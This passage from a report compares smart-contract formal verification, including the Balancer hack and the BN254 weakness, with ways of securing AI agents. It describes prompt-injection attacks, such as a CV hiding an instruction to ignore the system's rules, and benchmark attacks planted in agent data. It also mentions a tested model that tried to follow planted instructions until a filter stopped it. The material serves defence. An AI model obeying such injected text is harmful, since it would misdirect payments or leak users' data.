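| Transfer *x* to another customer, if the sender's balance is at least *x* | 0 | 0 |

If the rule holds before a call to any of these functions, it still holds afterward. The same is true of each later call, so no sequence of calls can leave the vault short of funds.

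The software uses symbols, such as *x* for the amount, instead of trying particular amounts and customers. This exposes cases that people forget to test. Suppose the transfer function reads both balances, writes the sender's new balance and then writes the recipient's. This works when the customers are different. But if a customer with 10 ether transfers 4 to themselves, the function writes 6 and then overwrites it with 14. The recorded total has risen by 4 but the vault holds no more ether than before, so the proof fails and the software shows the developer why.

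### A payment made too early

The invariant can't hold at every instant, because a function has to update its records one after another. Schaffranek (2024), in *Formal Verification for Dummies, Episode 2*, accepts these brief violations as long as the invariant holds when the contract is created, after every transaction, and right before any call to another contract. Developers often overlook the last condition, the one that catches reentrancy.

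Suppose the vault holds 100 ether and owes its customers 100, and one customer withdraws 10. The table compares a vault that pays before updating its records, as The DAO did, with one that updates them first.

| Moment | Pays first: ether held / recorded total | Updates first: ether held / recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| When the recipient's code starts running | 90 / 100 | 90 / 90 |
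| After the withdrawal | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |

Software that checked only the first and last rows, and treated the payment as harmless, would approve both versions and miss the mistake visible in the middle row. Certora's documentation describes a stricter check, called a strong invariant, that tests the rule before each outside call whose effects the software can't work out. Because the call itself sends the ether, the check here has to count the payment as already gone.

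After the call, the software assumes the rule still holds. This assumption is reasonable for the vault because outside code can take ether or change balances only by calling the vault's functions, and the proof covers each of them.

### What the proof leaves out

This invariant protects the customers as a group. If a faulty function let anyone move another customer's balance to their own account, a thief could withdraw the victim's money without the recorded total exceeding the ether held. A vault that blocked all withdrawals would also satisfy the invariant. The developers need further rules to cover these cases, such as one that lets only a customer reduce that customer's balance. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, in Ethereum's documentation, describes a formal specification as a set of such properties. Software can check each listed property, but it has no general way to detect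 a missing one.

A proof also depends on assumptions about anything outside the code being verified. Bräm, Eilers and colleagues point out that contracts often interact with unverified and possibly hostile code, which limits what a proof can safely assume. Suppose the vault held a token instead of ether, and the token's contract kept 1% of every transfer as a fee. If a customer deposited 100 tokens, the vault would record a balance of 100 but receive only 99. A proof that assumed transfers arrive in full would still succeed, even though the vault would owe more than it held after the first deposit.

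The software starts from every state that satisfies the rule, including some that the contract could never reach, so it may report a failure that can't happen. Developers sometimes add an assumption by hand to remove the false alarm, but Certora warns in its documentation that the proof then holds only if that assumption is true every time someone calls the contract.

A compiler can turn correct source code into faulty instructions, as happened with Curve in 2023. One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled instructions instead. According to Dafny (2025), the website of a programming language designed for verification, a team at the Ethereum software company ConsenSys began in 2022 to describe Ethereum's roughly 150 basic instructions precisely enough for such proofs. These proofs would still not protect against a stolen key, because a contract that accepts a thief's valid signature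 is working as specified.

### How a verified pool lost its money

Balancer is an exchange where customers trade against pools of tokens. People who supply the tokens receive shares in the pool. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error to drain many of Balancer's pools.

Contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole numbers, so they count money in tiny units and drop any fraction. Some tokens in the affected pools represent ether that is earning returns, and each is worth slightly more than one ether. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, give an example with an exchange rate of about 1.058. When a trader took 17 units of such a token, the pool should have valued them at 17.99 but rounded down to 17, undercharging by about 5.5%. On a trade of 17 million units, the same rounding would lose less than one unit, too little to be worth stealing.

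The attackers magnified the error by trading almost all the tokens out of a pool, then repeating the undervalued trades many times within one transaction. Balancer let traders owe a pool some of its own shares until the end of a transaction. The repeated trades made those shares cheap, so the attackers could settle the debt for much less than the tokens they had taken were worth.

Balancer's *Security* lists ten reviews of this version of the exchange, done by four companies in 2021 and 2022. Three covered parts unrelated to the theft. The table shows the other seven, using the dates and explanations the reviewers have since published.

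| Review | Reviewer | What it covered | The flaw at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Central vault, weighted and stable pools | Not yet in the code |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | The same | Not yet in the code, though auditors found similar errors |
| April 2021 | Certora | Central vault | Not yet in the code |
| September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to the stable pool and its mathematics | In other pools, outside the scope |
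| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear and "stable phantom" pools | Reported, with "undetermined severity" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable stable pool | Present, but the mathematical library was outside the scope |
| September 2022 | Certora | Composable stable pool | Present, and consistent with everything proved |

Only the last three reviews of Balancer covered pools that contained the flaw, although people often describe it as heavily audited. The attackers took most of the money from the composable stable pool, which is the stable phantom pool under a new name.

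Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that in 2021 the firm's auditors could not tell whether the rounding in the linear pools was exploitable. They recommended fuzzing, which runs the code automatically on huge numbers of varied inputs. They now say the thieves used the same flaw. A loss of one unit looks trivial in a report, and the auditors recall that the industry did not regard rounding as a serious risk in 2021. In 2023 a rounding error let attackers drain another protocol, Hundred Finance.

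A programmer noted in a code comment that rounding everything down would cause no error unless someone changed how the scaling factors worked. Starting in July 2021, developers added pools that did change this. The programmer had stated the assumption correctly, but in English, so no software checked it. An automatic test of the assumption would have failed as soon as the first new pool appeared.

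### What Certora had proved

Certora worked on the composable stable pool from June to September 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) lists three contracts in scope and states that the code was correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two companies had written. Certora also found some bugs. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gives the two main properties: customers' shares never add up to more than the total number of shares, and nobody can create new shares unless the pool's assets increase.

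Both properties can remain true while a pool loses its money. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and 100 ether, and a rounding error lets a trader take 30 ether for almost nothing. The pool still has 100 shares, and nobody has created any new ones. Each share is now worth 0.7 ether instead of 1, which neither property rules out.

Certora has since named two properties that would have ruled this out. One is that nobody can gain by swapping a token for another and back again. The other is that no customer's action can reduce the value of a share. Both are short and seem obvious in hindsight. Certora found the cause of the theft in less than three hours once it knew there was something to find. The same specialists would presumably have included these rules in 2022 if they had thought of them.

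The pool's formula is also hard for verification software to handle, which may have contributed. Certora replaced some of the pool's functions with simplified versions, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. The newer version of Balancer has a simpler design and was not vulnerable, but even for that version, Certora proved the swap-and-return rule only for a simplified pool and used ordinary tests where the full calculation was too complex. A developer who reads that a protocol is "formally verified" should therefore ask which properties were proved and which parts of the code the proof simplified.

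### The loss and the rescue

On the day of the Balancer hack, the security company Cyvers estimated losses at about $128 million (Bloomberg, *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer*, 2025). Balancer later reported that $121.1 million was stolen and $45.7 million was protected or recovered (AMBCrypto, *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*).

AMBCrypto subtracts the protected money from the $121.1 million and concludes that the attackers still held $75.4 million. But $19.3 million of the protected money was in pools that Balancer had paused, so it may never have left them. If the $121.1 million didn't include that $19.3 million, the attackers kept more than $75.4 million.

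Most of the rest came back because people had the power to intervene. StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens, used its multisig to retrieve about $21 million of them. Friendly hackers working under the safe harbour agreement recovered another $4.6 million. Balancer couldn't repair the faulty pools because it had made its core contracts impossible to change, so it could only release new pools and ask customers to move.

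### A broken assumption beneath correct code

On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, warned about a piece of mathematics called BN254. Tornado Cash and several other privacy services depend on it.

A Tornado Cash user deposits money and later withdraws it to a different account by sending the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which is data showing that they made one of the deposits, but not which one. (This is different from a proof about the contract's code.) The contract checks the proof using BN254, an elliptic curve on which certain calculations are supposed to be too hard to do. Someone who could do them might be able to forge a proof and withdraw money they never deposited.

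The foundation wrote that the curve "should now be treated as insecure", according to White. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the danger comes from today's computers, and that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. The foundation did not explain the weakness or say how much an attack would cost, so outsiders can't yet judge how likely one is. Justin Drake, a researcher there, saw a "material chance" that a single forged proof could empty Tornado Cash, and that the attack would cost far less than the money it holds. At the time of the warning, Tornado Cash held about $491 million, and two other services that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, together held about $96 million.

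A perfect proof about Tornado Cash's code would not have prevented this. It could show that the contract releases money only when the data passes the check, which is still true. But it would have had to assume that only a depositor can produce such data, because that depends on the curve and not on the program.

Tornado Cash's contracts are permanent, so nobody can move them to a stronger curve. The foundation could only advise users to withdraw over the coming weeks and "not rush". Anyone who misses the warning stays exposed. Permanent code does prevent thefts like the one at Bybit, which lost its ether when a thief tricked an administrator into replacing a contract's code. But it is safe only while every assumption it relies on holds, and some of those assumptions concern mathematics that people are still investigating.

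### Four obstacles to proving an agent safe

To repeat the vault's proof for an agent, a developer would need a precise rule, inputs that the rule can describe, a program small enough to analyse, and some assurance that the program will not change. An agent built on a language model meets none of these requirements.

Nobody has a complete specification of acceptable behaviour for an agent. A developer might forbid an email assistant to send private messages to outsiders, but the user may want it to send a contract to a lawyer or test results to a new doctor. Adding "unless the user would want this" fixes the rule in English but makes it useless for a proof, because the system contains no definition of what the user would want. An email assistant's purpose is much harder to write down than that of Balancer's pools, where specialists left out the property that mattered even though the purpose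 fits in a few equations.

Open-ended language is a separate difficulty. A proof can cover a huge number of inputs when the same reasoning applies to all of them. An amount in an Ethereum contract can take about 10⁷⁷ values, and the vault's proof covers them all as *x* because adding *x* to both sides of the rule has the same effect for every value. Emails lack this regularity, since the same request can appear as an order, a joke or a line in a story, and one added word can reverse a message's meaning. Even with a perfect rule about what the agent may do, a proof would have to show that none of these texts leads the model to break it.

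The learned function is also too large for current proof methods. An Ethereum contract is at most 24 kilobytes, while a large language model contains billions of learned numbers. In a simple type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Proof software can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the work still tends to grow very quickly with the size of the network. Language models have far more units and use more complicated operations.

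Finally, models and tools change after testing. OpenZeppelin finished its second audit of Balancer on 10 September 2021, and ten days later the developers added the pool that thieves would rob in 2025. An agent may change much more often, because its supplier can replace the model, its developer can edit the instructions, and another company can alter what a tool returns. A result about the old combination may not apply to the new one. This is the easiest of the four obstacles to reduce, since a developer can keep using one version of the model and tools until a replacement has passed the same tests. However, freezing software also prevents repairs, as it did with Tornado Cash.

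### Why randomness matters less than it seems

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a developer who sees a good answer can't be sure of getting it again. This randomness makes testing harder, and people often cite it as the reason nobody can verify a model, but it isn't the main obstacle to a proof.

Suppose a developer removed the randomness, so that the model always gave the same output for the same input. The email assistant might then forward the user's tax return to a stranger every time it received a certain message. The developer could reproduce the failure, which would help in studying it, but would still have no specification of which messages should lead to which actions, and no practical way to check all the messages that nobody had tried.

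Randomness doesn't prevent proofs about ordinary programs. Suppose a program shuffles a pack of cards by repeatedly swapping two cards chosen at random. Every swap leaves the same 52 cards in the pack, so the result contains each card once, whichever cards are chosen. The proof treats the random choices as another input. It works because "the same 52 cards" is a precise property and swapping is a simple operation.

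### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The closest thing to a proof against malicious text is the fix for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form acts as a database command. Programmers send the text separately from the command, which guarantees that no input can act as a command, so they don't have to recognize the malicious ones.

In its article of 8 December 2025, the NCSC warns that prompt injection works differently from SQL injection, though many security specialists assume they work the same way. Its example is a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the system that scores applications to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This looks like SQL injection, where a visitor's text is run as a database command, but a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data that a programmer could enforce.

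The NCSC thinks adding some separation afterward, for example by marking untrusted passages, can make attacks harder. But it is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. It also tells readers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its authority. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead. It adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organization can't accept the remaining risk.

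The NCSC also fears that as companies add language models to most of their software, a wave of attacks will follow like the one with SQL injection. People described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, because databases had by then become a core part of many websites and few of those sites were protected. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attacks rare. The outlook for language models is worse in one respect, because they lack the kind of complete fix that website owners in 2010 only needed to adopt.

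This argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't prove that every future model must have the same weakness. Somebody might design one that handles instructions and data separately throughout, but a company deploying an agent today has to use existing models.

### What people can establish about neural networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small neural networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. For example, they proved that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for a certain piece of advice stays within a set limit. The proof covered every combination of inputs in the stated range, which testing could not do.

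These results show that some learned systems can be verified. But they depended on the networks being small and on five measurements being enough to define when a piece of advice would be wrong. A language-model agent rarely meets these conditions. It may contain a small component that does, such as one that uses a few numbers to score payments for signs of fraud, and a proof about that component could be useful.

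Statistical guarantees are available for systems of any size. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent test tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tests without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Someone must be able to judge whether each result was acceptable, but no one has to write a specification that covers every case.

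That is valuable evidence about ordinary use, but a failure rate just below one in 1,000 would still mean almost 10,000 failures in 10 million tasks. The calculation also applies only to tasks like those in the test. An attacker looks for the inputs that the test missed, which is why defences with almost perfect scores against old attacks did so badly against new ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed a more ambitious approach called "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a calculated limit on the risk, that the AI will stay within the specification. The verifier could check each plan or program the AI produces, instead of the whole AI, and reject any without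 a valid proof, so the size of the learned function would matter much less.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson answer that such a proof is about the world model, not the world. For the email assistant, the model would have to predict what people do after reading a message. A model detailed enough for that may be impossible to build or check, and a simpler one could leave out whatever goes wrong. The BN254 case supports the critics, since its users relied on an assumption in pure mathematics, where a model should be easier to get right than in human affairs.

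Supporters can reply that engineers rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that a limited guarantee is better than none. This argument is convincing where a good model exists and the possible actions are few, as in controlling a chemical plant or a power grid. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that reads mail from strangers, because the proposal assumes a specification that nobody has managed to write.

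AI may reduce the work of proving properties of a contract, because it can now write long proofs. The auditors who used AI agents on Miden obtained 95 machine-checked proofs. A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or whether the AI is trustworthy. Developers who once proved only two or three properties of a pool may soon be able to prove dozens, and an AI that has read about earlier thefts could suggest rules such as Certora's two missing ones.

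Somebody still has to confirm that the proved statement is the one people care about. For a new exchange pool, a developer can read the rule that a share's value never falls and agree that it is right. For the email assistant, an AI could suggest thousands of rules about which messages to send and to whom, but a person reading them could not reliably tell whether they covered everything the user would object to.

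## Which limits around an agent can be checked like code?

Developers can check the limits on what an agent spends, whom it pays and which files it opens, because ordinary software enforces them. They can verify the small program that decides which of the agent's actions take effect, without proving anything about the model. This bounds some kinds of damage, but the agent can still make bad choices within the limits.

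### How fast do people stop a theft?

Smart contracts limit damage with spending caps, timelocks and emergency pauses. A cap works automatically, but a timelock or pause helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

Thieves emptied Drift in about 12 minutes, and people have usually taken longer than that to trigger an emergency pause. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of 183 victims of DeFi incidents between 2018 and 2022 had an emergency pause. Only 51 of them used it within 48 hours. Of those 51, 26 took more than six hours and only one acted within the first hour.

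In 56% of the attacks, the thief used more than one transaction, which left defenders some time to respond. Often the thief put an attack contract on the blockchain before using it, so its instructions were already public. For attacks on a protocol's design, the time between publishing the contract and using it averaged about an hour. Software might have recognized the attack in that time and paused the protocol, but the researchers knew of no tool that did so at the time of their study.

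A cap on the payout rate limits the loss when people react slowly. If a contract can pay out at most *r* dollars an hour and people need *t* hours to stop it, the loss can't exceed *r* × *t*. With a limit of $100,000 an hour and a six-hour response, that is $600,000. Without the limit, a thief could take everything in the first minute. Agents also act while their owners are asleep, so they need limits that work without human intervention.

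### A small program between the model and its tools

"Reference monitor" is security engineers' term for a program that checks every action. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor offers no protection if the agent can alter it or reach a tool without going through it. It can be very small. One guard for agents with cryptocurrency wallets, described below, has about 300 lines of code.

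Many agents have no program that enforces their limits. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that carry out any correctly formatted request, even one that company policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable reservation. The policy exists only as text in the model's instructions. If the model doesn't follow it, the cancellation goes through without an error.

A simple spending cap can prevent an expensive mistake. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the transfer, whatever caused the error.

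### One payment, three limits

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices under three rules. It can pay only suppliers on an allowlist of approved recipients, which it cannot edit. Each supplier can receive at most $10,000 a month. Any payment above $2,000 waits 24 hours, during which an accountant can cancel it.

The agent reads an invoice and requests $8,000 for a printing firm. The harness finds the firm on the allowlist and takes the bank account number from there, not from the invoice. The firm has already received $1,500 this month, so this payment would bring the total to $9,500, which is under the cap. The harness immediately deducts the $8,000 from the remaining allowance and notifies the accountant. A day later, it sends exactly the payment it stored.

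The table shows what would happen to this request and to four others made in its place.

| Request | Allowlist | Cap | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to the printing firm for a real job | Passes | Passes | Accountant finds nothing wrong | Paid a day late |
| $8,000 to a stranger | Refused | – | – | No loss |
| $80,000 to the printing firm | Passes | Refused | – | No loss |
| $8,000 to the printing firm for a job it never did | Passes | Passes | Accountant may notice | Possible loss of $8,000 |
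| $1,900 to the printing firm for a job it never did | Passes | Passes | Does not apply | Loss of $1,900 |

A developer could prove from these rules that no sequence of requests sends one supplier more than $10,000 a month, but not that the invoices are genuine. The worst case also grows with the allowlist. With 40 suppliers, the agent could misspend $400,000 a month without breaking a rule, so the company should cap the total as well. Adding a supplier needs its own delay, since an attacker would otherwise start by requesting a new one.

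### Policy engines

A policy engine applies rules to every tool call, not only to payments. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that creates a policy from the user's request at the start of a task. The harness submits each proposed call to the engine before running it. If the engine rejects a call, the model receives a message identifying the value and the test it failed, so the model can try something else. After an allowed call, the engine records the result so that later decisions can depend on it. A company could use this to block messages to outsiders once the agent has opened a confidential file.

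An approval gives little protection if somebody can change the action afterward, as happened at Tornado Cash. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request, including the recipient and the version of any document. A separate program, the only one able to send email or money, recalculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the request and acts only if nothing has changed. The model also works with reference numbers and short summaries instead of full confidential documents, so it has less to leak.

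They tested the system on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 629 cases (0.6%), compared with 31% for the same agent without a defence. The defence also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70% to 61%. The main tests used a small model from 2024, so the completion rates are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. The fingerprint check matters more here because it doesn't depend on the model. It refused all 25 attempts to misuse or forge an approval.

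Agents that run computer commands are harder to control, because a short command can start a long program. Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, runs each command on a temporary copy of the files and holds back its network requests. It records what the command does, then either applies the changes or discards them. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One is that data marked secret never leaves the local network, however many steps the agent takes.

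Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, which includes only attacks whose every action it could record and interpret. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. The researchers refined its rules using runs from the same benchmarks, so false alarms would probably be more common elsewhere.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the steps such a system would follow if, for example, a user asked an agent to pay a plumber's bill that arrived by email.

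1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns those two values.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan, labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

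An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. But the instruction could still make the second model return the wrong account number. The labels allow a policy to catch this by forbidding payments to an account number that came from an email.

That policy would also block the plumber's genuine bill, which is why CaMeL fails to complete some legitimate tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. It adds that the design roughly doubles the number of model calls and assumes that the user's request is safe. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that developers must also document the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planner has to know it before seeing any output.

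In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The table combines their results across models and leaves out the attacked CaMeL runs that never finished.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
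| Randori, checks always on | 103 of 144 (72%) | 2 of 1,296 |

In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, separating the two models would normally stop the attack even without policy checks, because the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. Turning the checks on stopped the remaining attacks but also prevented nearly half the useful work. The checks might still be more useful than they appear here, because these were the benchmark's standard attacks, and an attacker who studied CaMeL might do much better against the version without checks.

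Randori avoids most of this drawback. Before reading any outside data, its planner decides which outside values the agent may trust. Both successful attacks on it involved the same task. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

The interpreter itself can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result counted as trusted. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean and proved that it rules out this kind of leak.

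An agent that clicks through screens is a harder case, because its planner hasn't seen the pages in advance and has to include alternatives for what might appear. An attacker can use a hostile page to steer the agent into the wrong alternative without adding any steps to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of the design for such agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the larger models tested.

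### Proof-Gated Signing

A check made before a blockchain transaction can be out of date by the time the transaction runs. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) therefore checks the outcome again inside the transaction.

When an agent proposes a transaction, a guard first simulates it and lists its effects on the wallet. A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, then looks for any price within 0.5% of the oracle's at which those effects would break the owner's policy. In the tests, the policy limited the loss on each transaction to

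3% of the value sent out + $25,

not counting approved payments, and limited total losses to $5,000 per session. Payments could go only to two approved recipients, with caps of $20,000 and $10,000.

If the simulated transaction passes, the guard writes conditions for the real one and has the solver prove that any outcome meeting them also satisfies the policy. Suppose the agent wants to trade $10,000 of one token and the simulation returns $9,950 of another. The guard allows 1% less than the simulated amount, so the wallet must receive at least about $9,850 worth. The wallet is a smart contract and checks this condition in the same atomic transaction as the trade. If the exchange's owner has meanwhile changed the code to return only $100, the trade fails and the wallet loses only the transaction fee.

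Ghosh tested the guard on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 100 (71%) | 100 (83%) |
| Simulation and policy check only | 81 (58%) | 117 (98%) |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (94%) | 117 (98%) |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker acted between the check and the transaction. Simulation alone missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40, but no attacker profited in any of them under the full system. The full system's nine failures all involved a series of trades, each losing about 1.8%, which the policy allowed. The session limit kept the attacker's gain below $4,800 each time.

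Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge the transactions in a smaller set of scenarios. It prevented 58% of the harmful ones, compared with 93% for the guard. In one attack, the attacker altered a contract after the check. The model approved this attack two times out of five without seeing the simulation and five out of five after seeing it, because the simulation had shown nothing wrong. But the model also flagged risks that the guard ignores. It objected to every large trade that set no minimum price, before anyone had tried to exploit one. Using both would therefore make sense, as long as the guard has the final say.

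In a further 20 episodes, two Claude models operated the wallet themselves, each attempting ten tasks. Six of the tasks contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange. Both proposed sending money to a fake bridge, and the guard refused each time. The smaller model also reported trying to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter in its own software blocked those attempts before they reached the guard. The guard therefore received very few harmful proposals from real agents, so the episodes are weak evidence of how well it works. The refusals also don't show that the guard can tell a fake bridge from a genuine one, because it would have refused either unless the owner had approved it.

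Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the 94% doesn't predict performance against other attackers. An independent audit also found that the first version, and therefore its proof, used the wrong quantity. It counted the amount the wallet sent as the payment, even when the token's contract took part of that amount as a fee.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Most of the attacks that got past these systems used actions the rules allowed, including all four successful attacks on Ma and Schmid's system. In three of those four, the agent performed a permitted type of action for a person the attacker had chosen. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another policy engine, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

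Narrower permissions help with some of these cases. An agent that handles one invoice could be allowed to pay only that supplier, up to the amount on the purchase order. But somebody has to supply the purchase order, and many tasks have no equivalent document. Sistla and colleagues point out that no formal monitor can stop an agent from making a harmful change to a file it is allowed to edit. They judge that between 22% and 28% of the runs in their two benchmarks would need a model to inspect the content.

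### Why are email and code harder than payments?

A payment has an amount and a recipient, so a few rules can cover most of what might go wrong. An email's recipient is just as easy to check, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing outgoing mail only to approved addresses. But with that rule, the agent couldn't answer a new customer, and it could still send the wrong salary list to an approved colleague.

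The same problem arises when an agent edits code. Deleting a line may remove a security check or just clean up obsolete code, and a rule about which files the agent can edit either allows both or blocks both.

Writing the rules is difficult even when a company has a policy in plain English. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns such policies into checks on tool calls. Before any correction, 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline had structural defects, as did 7 of 53 for a shop. Some referred to information that the tool doesn't receive. Depending on the software, a rule like that blocks either every call or none. Staff would soon notice if every call were blocked, but a rule that blocks nothing could go unnoticed until an attacker found it.

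Software can find these defects automatically, but it can't detect when a well-formed rule misstates the policy. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems typically have a language model translate the policy into rules and don't verify the translation. Good rules may also take years to develop. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community needed around five years to develop practical rules for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

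### Most agent actions have no rollback

Proof-Gated Signing can check a trade's outcome because a blockchain can undo the entire transaction if the check fails. Most agents can't undo their actions this way. Suppose an agent books a $400 flight and then finds that every hotel is full. It has to cancel the flight separately, and the airline may keep $150. A smart contract could make both bookings in one atomic transaction, so the flight booking would fail if the hotel booking did.

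Putting the irreversible step last can reduce this loss. For example, the harness could require the agent to reserve a refundable hotel room before it buys the flight. This works only if at most one step is irreversible, because with two non-refundable bookings, the second could fail after the agent has made the first.

Tether gets closer to a rollback by discarding file changes and network requests before they take effect. This protects the user's own computer well, but once a request is sent, its effects are on somebody else's server. Many programs need a reply before they can continue, so the monitor has to release a request without knowing what the program will do next.

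For an email, the practical substitute is to save a draft or delay sending for a few minutes so that a person or another program can cancel it.

Even on a blockchain, atomicity only prevents a transaction from stopping halfway. Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip was a complete and valid payment, so atomicity did not roll it back.

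## Can audits and bug bounties work for AI agents?

Audits and bounties can work for the harness, tools and permissions around a model, where faults are much like those in a smart contract. When applied to the model itself, they measure how often an attack worked on one version. That evidence is useful but soon goes out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run bounty programmes that cover agents but exclude jailbreaks.

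### What makes contracts easy to check

Contract auditors examine a fixed version of the code, and users can compare that version with what is on the blockchain. A company can do something similar for its harness by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each release. But many companies use a model that runs on a supplier's servers. They may be able to request a particular version, but they have to trust that the supplier is running it.

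Outsiders can also read a contract's code. If a harness is public, a reviewer can notice that it pays any recipient the model names. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run as many experiments as they like, but nobody can read the weights and find the sentence that will make the model misbehave.

Someone who finds a flaw in a contract can prove it by running the theft once on a simulated copy of the blockchain. An attack on a model may work on one run and fail on the next, so the finder has to show how often it works. Suppose a company accepts an attack that works in at least 5 of 10 runs. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail this test about one time in six, and one that works 40% of the time would pass more than one time in three. With 100 runs and a threshold of 50, both errors fall below 3%, but each report takes ten times as many runs to check.

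The possible loss from a flaw is easy to price only if the agent handles money. If 1,000 agents can each spend $500, a flaw that lets an attacker control all of them puts $500,000 at risk, and a company could offer 10% of that as a reward for reporting the flaw. A leaked inbox has no such price, so somebody has to judge how serious the leak is.

Repairing a harness also differs from repairing a model. If a harness takes account numbers only from a list of suppliers, no invoice can redirect a payment to an account outside that list, however the attacker words it. Training a model to refuse one reported message may stop that message but not a reworded one. Rerunning the original attack is therefore a much weaker test of a repair to a model than of a repair to a harness.

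### What the three companies pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing one for ordinary security flaws. An attack qualifies if, at least half the time, an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

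Anthropic's public policy on bug reports, dated 7 May 2026, covers its code and infrastructure. Every report must include a working demonstration that Anthropic can repeat. Researchers may report ways around the approval prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the company warned that it would probably close these reports as duplicates because it was already preparing a general fix. If users let Claude Code edit files without asking, Anthropic holds them responsible when other software runs an edited file.

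Google announced its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among the exclusions, yet the programme pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak data without approval. The exclusion seems to apply to injections that affect only what the model writes. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report unsafe content through the product's feedback tool, which records the model version and context. Google's staff can then use the report to retrain the whole model.

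| Company | What it pays for | What it excludes | Published rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, leaked data, other harmful agent actions | Jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
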